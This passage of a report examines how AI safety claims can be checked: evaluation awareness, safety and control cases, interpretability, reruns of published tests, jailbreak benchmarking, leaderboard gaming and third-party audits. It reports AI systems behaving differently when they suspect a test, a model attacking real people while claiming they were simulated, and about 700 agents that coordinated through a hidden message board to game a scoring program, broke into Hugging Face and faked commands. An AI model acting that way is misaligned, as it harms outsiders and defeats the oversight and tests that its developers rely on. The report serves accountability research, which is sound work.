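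Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test when asked, and a model that can may not think about it otherwise. But some models do think about it unprompted. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider the possibility and dismiss it, or accept it and carry on as usual, so behaviour may have changed in far fewer than 96% of cases.

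Anthropic's audit came closer to measuring how test awareness influenced behaviour. Its investigators examined the model's internal signals, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, that the judge found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

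The direction matters because a model might behave well when it thinks someone is watching, or badly when it thinks nothing real is at stake. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed them a lot. A correct description moved the scores in the opposite direction from a wrong one.

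Other results appear to conflict with this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, chosen because it had been revealing before. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's. If it holds up, reassuring findings about older models may not carry over to new ones.

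Some evaluators already think the problem prevents a sound assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Developers could also use evaluation awareness to excuse failures, arguing that the model misbehaved only because it thought the situation was unreal. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which the model tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. In replications, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even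 when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A company that wants its safety claim to be refutable should therefore agree in advance that these failures count against it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Defenders of safety cases answer Seth and Sankarapu that regulators of aviation and medical devices act on such arguments without demanding certainty. Several weak pieces of evidence might together make a hidden objective very unlikely, even if no test could rule it out. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand the failures of aircraft and medical devices much better than anyone understands those of AI models, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which those products operate.

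Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes such an argument about AI. It bases its claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" on four other claims, about the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. Each of the four uses a weaker term, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Drawing a stronger conclusion from them together is reasonable if they are largely independent. If each one halved the odds of misalignment, together they would divide the odds by 16. But if all four depended on tests that the models recognised as tests, they could share one flaw, and together they might do little more than halve the odds. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be more aware of being evaluated than it believes.

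Numbered claims let a critic say exactly which step fails. METR did such a review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though METR said that the company made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change. A review on these terms can find gaps in the reasoning, but readers must still trust Anthropic's account of the evidence.

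Some safety cases avoid the absence claim. A control safety case is meant to show that monitoring and other restrictions would keep harm low even if the model were misaligned. It makes a rate claim, which testers can check by measuring how often the safeguards stop bad actions. Seth and Sankarapu consider this useful, but they point out that laws often require evidence about the model itself.

Control also depends on monitors that keep working as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call the ability to monitor models "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK institute's tests that many of the properties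 monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Showing that a control claim holds for one model is therefore weak evidence that it holds for the next, so the company needs to test the claim again with each release.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. If they could find a hidden objective there, it would matter less that the model concealed it in tests. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about nine in ten flagged answers would be honest.

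In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams with interpretability tools and access to the training data did much better than a team with neither, so the comparison does not show how much the tools contributed.

Sceptics of interpretability have evidence too. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating these concepts, have done worse than simpler methods in several studies. A probe might also give the same result every time without tracking the property that matters for safety. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal, since the proposal would then replace one fragile kind of assurance with another.

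They propose requiring three kinds of evidence that agree: a probe, an experiment that alters internal signals to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They estimate that outsiders could already run probes and small experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using secure hardware. Collecting all three kinds of evidence is not yet feasible for the largest models, and independent checkers rarely get the access they need.

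Seth and Sankarapu also say they would revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. They would also revise it if internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. If internal evidence cannot be made reproducible, they want governments to ask companies for narrower claims.

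A company can already make a narrower claim than "our model has no hidden objective." It could say that a named outside team searched for one for six weeks with white-box access and found none, and that the same methods had found eight of ten objectives that other researchers had planted in similar models. Anyone could challenge this by finding a hidden objective, or by repeating the trials with planted objectives and getting worse results. A reader who had put the chance of a hidden objective at 10% should lower it to about 2%, provided that a real one is no harder to find than a planted one.

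## Open evaluations: publishing tests that anyone can rerun

A sceptic doesn't have to believe the original testers of an open evaluation, because someone the sceptic trusts more can rerun it. But few published AI results come with enough detail for that, and a rerun can produce a different result even when everyone involved is honest.

### What a stranger needs

To repeat the painkiller test described earlier, a stranger would need the following:

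| What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including any hidden instructions to the model | Small changes in wording can change the answers |
| Scoring code and grading instructions | Graders may disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | A company may offer several versions under one name |
| Settings, such as the randomness and maximum length of answers | A short limit can cut off an answer before it becomes dangerous |
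| Raw answers, each with its grade | Others can check the grading without querying the model |
| Number of attempts, including discarded ones | More attempts give the model more chances to fail |

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a study of automated safety audits, is a good example of a full release. For every run, the researchers recorded which model they tested, which model questioned it and which model graded it, along with the settings, transcript, verdict and score. Anyone can recalculate the results from these files at almost no cost. Doing so could expose an arithmetic mistake or an unfair grade, but only a fresh run can show that the transcripts are genuine.

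Most published results leave out information needed to rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, test and measure. In 96.5% of the groups, at least one setting needed for a rerun was missing. Results from tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, never included both the plan and the limits of the test. For the 180 pairs of model and test where both the developer and an outsider had published results, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave about 17% of them on average.

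### Attempts and graders

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much a result can depend on the number of attempts. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and fairly old model, without using a jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of their three grading methods found a harmful answer. They then sent each request 100 times and counted it as a success if the grader judged any of the answers harmful. The success rate rose to 50% under one grader and 100% under another.

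If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one. A company that tries once and a critic who tries 90 times could therefore publish very different figures for the same model, and both could be correct.

The choice of grader can matter even more. One jailbreak translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the answers back into English. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that looked for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time according to an AI grader that also checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English. But the AI grader reported 37% success on a jailbreak that used science-fiction stories, while a trained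 classifier reported none. The researchers had no human verdicts on the individual answers, so they could not say how often each grader was wrong.

Human graders can recognise an answer that is useless even though it doesn't refuse, and many readers will find their judgement easier to accept. But they are expensive, they disagree with one another, and a later team can't reproduce their grading exactly. An AI grader can mark thousands of answers cheaply, and other teams can use it too while it remains available. However, its mistakes tend to be systematic, and it may come from the company whose model is being tested. A sensible compromise is to have an AI grade every answer and people grade a random sample, and to publish how often they agree.

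*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. It covers whether companies compared their AI graders with people or with other AI graders. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025, on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) and o3 (OpenAI). These reports were among the most detailed of the time, but none gave full details of how the testers had prompted the model, and none specified what result would have refuted the company's conclusion.

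A virology test that OpenAI gave to o3 shows why a report should include the test's format. The model had to pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later used a harder version that required every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability. This was probably not deliberate, because OpenAI had said which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

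### Downloadable and company-run models

Downloadable models are the easiest to retest because anyone can keep an unchanged copy. But many safety claims concern a product that includes filters and hidden instructions, which the download may lack. Testing the company's live service covers these, but the company can alter or withdraw the service. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, warns that the availability and behaviour of the models "can change over time". If a later test gives a different result, the company can say the model has changed, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the original result was wrong.

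Even an unchanged model doesn't always give the same scores. For *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), researchers predicted in writing that scores computed on two graphics processors would agree to within 0.05 in at least 95% of cases. The scores agreed that closely in only 37% to 41% of cases. Small differences may cancel out in an average over many questions, but anyone repeating a test should still decide beforehand how close a match they require.

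Publishing a model also doesn't mean that anyone will check the claims made about it. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on downloadable models and found that only eight included a third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, the developers had copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed.

Being able to test the released model did help with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The entry took second place. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta labelled it "Experimental" but did not say that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. LMArena, which runs the site, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that Meta should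 have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena then tested the ordinary version, which ranked 32nd according to a user's post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different tests.

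### Choosing which scores to show

Llama 4 was also at the centre of a wider dispute about Chatbot Arena, where companies could test several variants of a model under false names and publish only the best one's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there in the month before Llama 4's release.

Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates skill from the results of paired contests. On the scale it uses, the chance that model A beats model B is:

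1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

Every score is partly luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote. The best of several scores therefore tends to be too high, even if the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. By the formula, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of contests.

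LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was only noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks its best score benefits from noise. If the margins of about 21 points were 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that it disappears as new votes come in after release.

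Singh and colleagues' larger estimates deserve less weight. They report that testing 10 variants in a simulation raised the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere that testing 20 raised it by about 50. As LMArena noted, the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers chose. Most of the team also worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena said any company could test privately and that the policy had been public since March 2024.

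The website, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its policy of 30 April 2026 still lets companies test several unreleased variants and see the results privately, but the score of a model tested this way stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. If a company publishes a score shortly before release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena has also published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. They still cannot see the scores of variants that a company chose not to release. A company could select safety test results in the same way, so its report on a safety test should state how many attempts it discarded.

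### Public or secret questions

When the questions are public, critics can look for errors, judge whether the test measures what the company says it measures, and run it themselves. But developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, because models learn from huge amounts of internet text. This is called contamination, and it raises scores without a matching improvement in real use. A model may also find the answers during the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp.

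Singh and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain by training on material that resembles a test. They trained versions of one model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar questions. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and doesn't represent the live leaderboard, but the experiment is still relevant to fixed public tests. A developer who trained on the actual questions could probably gain more.

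Outsiders usually can't tell how much contamination there is. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 transparency index found no major developer that adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests it reported.

Secret questions are harder to train on, but readers have to trust whoever keeps them. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Their agreement barred Epoch AI from revealing this without OpenAI's permission, which came only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. When Epoch AI did disclose the funding, it didn't say who owned the problems or who could see them.

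Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later supplied those facts. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role. The agreement about using the problems for training was only verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

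None of this proves that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but he also wrote that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" (quoted in The Decoder). He was waiting for the set of 50 problems, which did not yet exist.

A held-back set lets testers compare a model's score on problems the company has seen with its score on problems it hasn't. But 50 held-back problems are too few to detect a small advantage. If a model solved about a quarter of all 300 problems, its score on those 50 would have to be about 13 percentage points lower than on the other 250 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

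Governments can also keep secret tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a 2026 programme in which NIST, the US government's standards institute, tests models on data their developers have not seen. This protects against contamination, but it won't satisfy someone who distrusts the government. A university and a government institute could each write and keep a secret test of the same claim, so that a sceptic would have to distrust both to dismiss the results. Each could also publish a hash of its questions beforehand to prove later that it had not changed them.

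Some tests are too dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions about making biological weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to sort safety claims into tiers. Researchers would publish everything for an ordinary claim. If publishing the material would be dangerous, they would show it to confidential reviewers, and readers would have to rely on them. If even that was too risky, researchers could still describe the result but not use it to argue that a model was safe to release. This rule would remove much of the advantage of secrecy, though it would apply only to papers submitted to the conference.

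### How often repeats succeed

Independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research, and researchers have little incentive to try to overturn published results, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). The paper argues that safety claims need much tougher checking. The few large studies of safety tests have had mixed results.

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code for 31 safety tests published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers worked separately on each available set of code, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging, and the study counted the better outcome. Only 39% ran without changes, and only 16% had flawless installation instructions. The study did not check whether the code gave the published results, so the share of results that others could reproduce may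 be lower. People who repair broken code in different ways may also run slightly different tests. Openness also created a risk, because some of the published files contained successful jailbreak answers with no warning or access control.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got better results by having AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreaks. The agents took an average of 28 minutes per jailbreak and rebuilt eight of them from the text of the paper alone. The researchers then ran the jailbreaks under conditions as close as possible to the original ones. On average, success rates were only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published figures. Individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, with a typical gap of 5.7 points.

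When a rebuilt jailbreak fell more than 10 points short of the published figure, an agent tried to fix it, and the system kept the new version if it did at least as well as the old one. Jailbreaks that did better than published got no such correction, so the results probably make the original papers look more reliable than they are. Still, the study suggests that AI agents can make repeating these tests much cheaper.

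Reuel and colleagues found only 181 cases in which different organisations had published results for the same model on the same measure. In 52% of them, the scores differed by more than 5%. Many of these differences may have come from different settings or from chance, since the researchers did not adjust for random variation. But a reader who saw only one of the scores could not have known that another organisation had reported a different one. Readers usually have only one score to see, because for 98% of the pairs of model and test in the collection, only one party had reported a result.

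### Who can rerun a frontier test

A small university team can afford to run simple tests. Suppose the painkiller test uses 3,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, and the company charges $20 per million tokens. Running the model would cost $60. If two pharmacists each spent a minute grading every conversation, they would need 100 hours in total, which would cost far more than running the model.

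Tests of AI agents take more skill and money because testers have to build a realistic environment, give the model tools and let it work for a long time. Guidance on these tests is also less settled. The July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out red-teaming and agent tests, and refers readers elsewhere for agents.

Access is often a bigger obstacle than money to rerunning tests on the newest models. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A university without that access could not repeat the work. Companies seldom promise to arrange repeat tests themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's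 safety framework 25% on this point because the framework left outside testing largely to the company's discretion.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published their own evaluations. But outsiders still could not reproduce the most consequential safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key passages and relied heavily on internal methods.

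### What a non-expert gains

Someone who will never run a test can still benefit if rival experts can run it. But a lack of reported problems is reassuring only if somebody was likely to look for them, so publishing the code for a test that nobody reruns adds very little. Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds of being true, and no one would wrongly refute a true claim. If there was a 60% chance that a critic would by now have exposed a false claim, the lack of any refutation should raise the reader's estimate to about 71%. If that chance was only 5%, the estimate should rise only to about 51%.

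It is much better evidence when a rival or critic repeats the test and publishes the results, especially with new questions and a different grader. If ten teams ran the translation jailbreak and graded the answers by searching for refusal phrases, they might all report success rates near 96% and be misled by the same grading method.

Even when a rerun reproduces the original result, readers must trust the people who wrote the questions and the people or models that graded the answers. If a company runs the model, readers must also trust that it gave testers the same model as everyone else. The company could recognise a tester's account or a well-known question and send the request to a better-behaved version. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and rewording the questions, as campaigners and journalists can when they test live products.

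## Third-party audits: access, procedure and levels of assurance

Someone who reruns a published test can't see the models a company keeps for its own use, the results it left out, or the discussions that led to a release. An auditor can see some of this, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement. The public then has to trust the auditor about whatever the agreement keeps secret.

The most detailed plan for such audits is the January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before co-founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a non-profit think tank trying to work out how to make third-party auditing "effective and universal". According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR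 and Apollo Research, which assess AI models and would gain work and access if companies adopted the proposals. But they are frank about how weak existing assessments are, including their own.

### From contract to published report

An audit begins with a contract that states which risks and systems the auditor will examine and what each side must do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the audit if they find something important. They also advise auditors to write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results.

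An audit with a narrow scope can mislead readers even when every finding is correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. An auditor might confirm that the painkiller chatbot is safe while the company's staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. The company might loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves, or a thief might steal the model and run it without filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

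Once the company and the auditor agree on the scope, the company gives the auditor access to models, documents, logs and staff. To protect trade secrets, auditors may work at the company's offices or on computers that it supplies and monitors. But the company should not be able to watch the tests, since it could later train its models on the questions. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

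The auditors then run their own tests, repeat some of the company's, and compare its written policies with what staff say happens in practice. Before publication, the company can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, but it could also use this stage to press for a more favorable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's objections, include them in the final record where appropriate, and send disputes they cannot settle to arbitration or a similar process.

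The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases a regulator, receive the full report. The public gets a summary or a redacted version, which should state what the auditors examined, how confident they are, and what they concluded. If the company writes the summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. A change to the model or its safeguards can make an audit out of date within days, so the paper proposes that certificates lapse or go under review after any important change.

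### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion based on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assume large investments soon after that.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors still take on trust | When feasible |
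|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, internal safety cases, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
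| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, any relevant record or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, inspections at short notice, several separate audit teams | That nobody has found a way to cheat that is unknown to the experts who designed the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

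At level 1, auditors might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could notice an obvious gap in the company's documents, but would probably miss deliberate concealment. Level 2 auditors can also catch carelessness, selective reporting and policies that staff ignore, because they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Level 3 auditors should be able to detect most concealment. Level 4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

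A sceptic who thinks AI companies are careless, or too generous when they judge their own work, can learn something from the first two levels, but one who thinks they would lie to an auditor has much less to gain. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a very sceptical party would not rely even on level 3 when the stakes were very high. They also note that audits in other industries have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

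Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice, and consider METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk to be among the first level 1 audits. When their paper came out, most outside evaluators had only the access available to the public. The few with more access usually had a short time with one model, and had to rely on the company's statements about almost everything else. The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

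Levels 3 and 4 are out of reach partly because nobody can yet account reliably for all of a large AI company's computing. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to know what all the company's chips were doing, including any chips it had not disclosed. They would also need tools for proving how a company trained a model, and automatic monitoring that detects changes in its behaviour. Level 4 requires ways to detect tampering with the chips, which can mean destroying a sample of them in testing. Companies would have to open nearly all their records to outsiders, which none has done.

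### What companies have let assessors see

Before 2026, the deepest access went to two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues list what they knew such assessors had received: the ability to query the models, some of the models' written reasoning, versions trained to comply with harmful requests, a limited set of internal documents, one staff interview, and private assurances from companies on particular points.

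Companies seldom gave anyone more than a few weeks of access before release. Evaluators also had practical problems, such as tight query limits and model updates midway through testing that made their earlier results useless.

Some assessors have reviewed a company's reasoning instead of testing its model. In March 2026 METR began to examine Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any of the company's less capable models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a confidential supplement on 6 March. METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered the finished review on 27 April.

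Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low, even if everyone had chosen that answer. Five people initially chose a different answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

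METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It told Anthropic that the published sentence was inaccurate, and expected the company to correct it. A member of the public could not have found this error, because finding it required non-public information. But METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, so it still had to rely on the company's account of what the other four had said.

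METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating an important field of research. Under the terms of this pilot, Anthropic could have redacted sensitive passages or vetoed the review, but it did neither. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one on the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction.

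METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

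METR wrote a private report for each company and a single public one. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. They could also withdraw without any announcement, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did so. METR said it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

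METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. But the assessment was not a full company audit as Brundage and colleagues define one. It covered one month and a single kind of risk, and its findings on each company remain private. No AI company or auditor appears to have published a full audit of a frontier developer between January and early December 2026.

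### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to the exercises. OpenAI then let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigate at its offices. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August.

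The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the exercises had contributed. The investigators could not look into how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

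The original plan allowed two days on site. The investigators reported gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way cannot show how many agents took part. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board. The investigators also received the board's contents, more than 70,000 messages and files.

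The investigators matched messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that had written or read them to work out what had happened. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated from it that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

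OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. Many had tasks they could not complete as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the code that counted as proof of success. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the code, so they looked for ways to fool the program. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers.

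This changed the public account of the agents' motive and the size of the attack. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). But the outsiders did not discover the message board, which OpenAI had disclosed at a security conference three weeks earlier (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

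About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An audit of only OpenAI's public products would have missed that model. Brundage and colleagues warn about this kind of abstraction error.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for nearly all of their evidence. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the internal model. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. It also told the investigators that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. They could confirm a few points from other sources. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

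Some of the records may have been unreliable even if OpenAI was honest. At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands, where an agent seemed to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator powers over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

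The three investigators also had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. OpenAI provided free computing worth an estimated $400,000. The model once overlooked a large amount of data, and once reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but said they were not confident that they would have.

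OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed the public report to quote 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR stood by its conclusions but said it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

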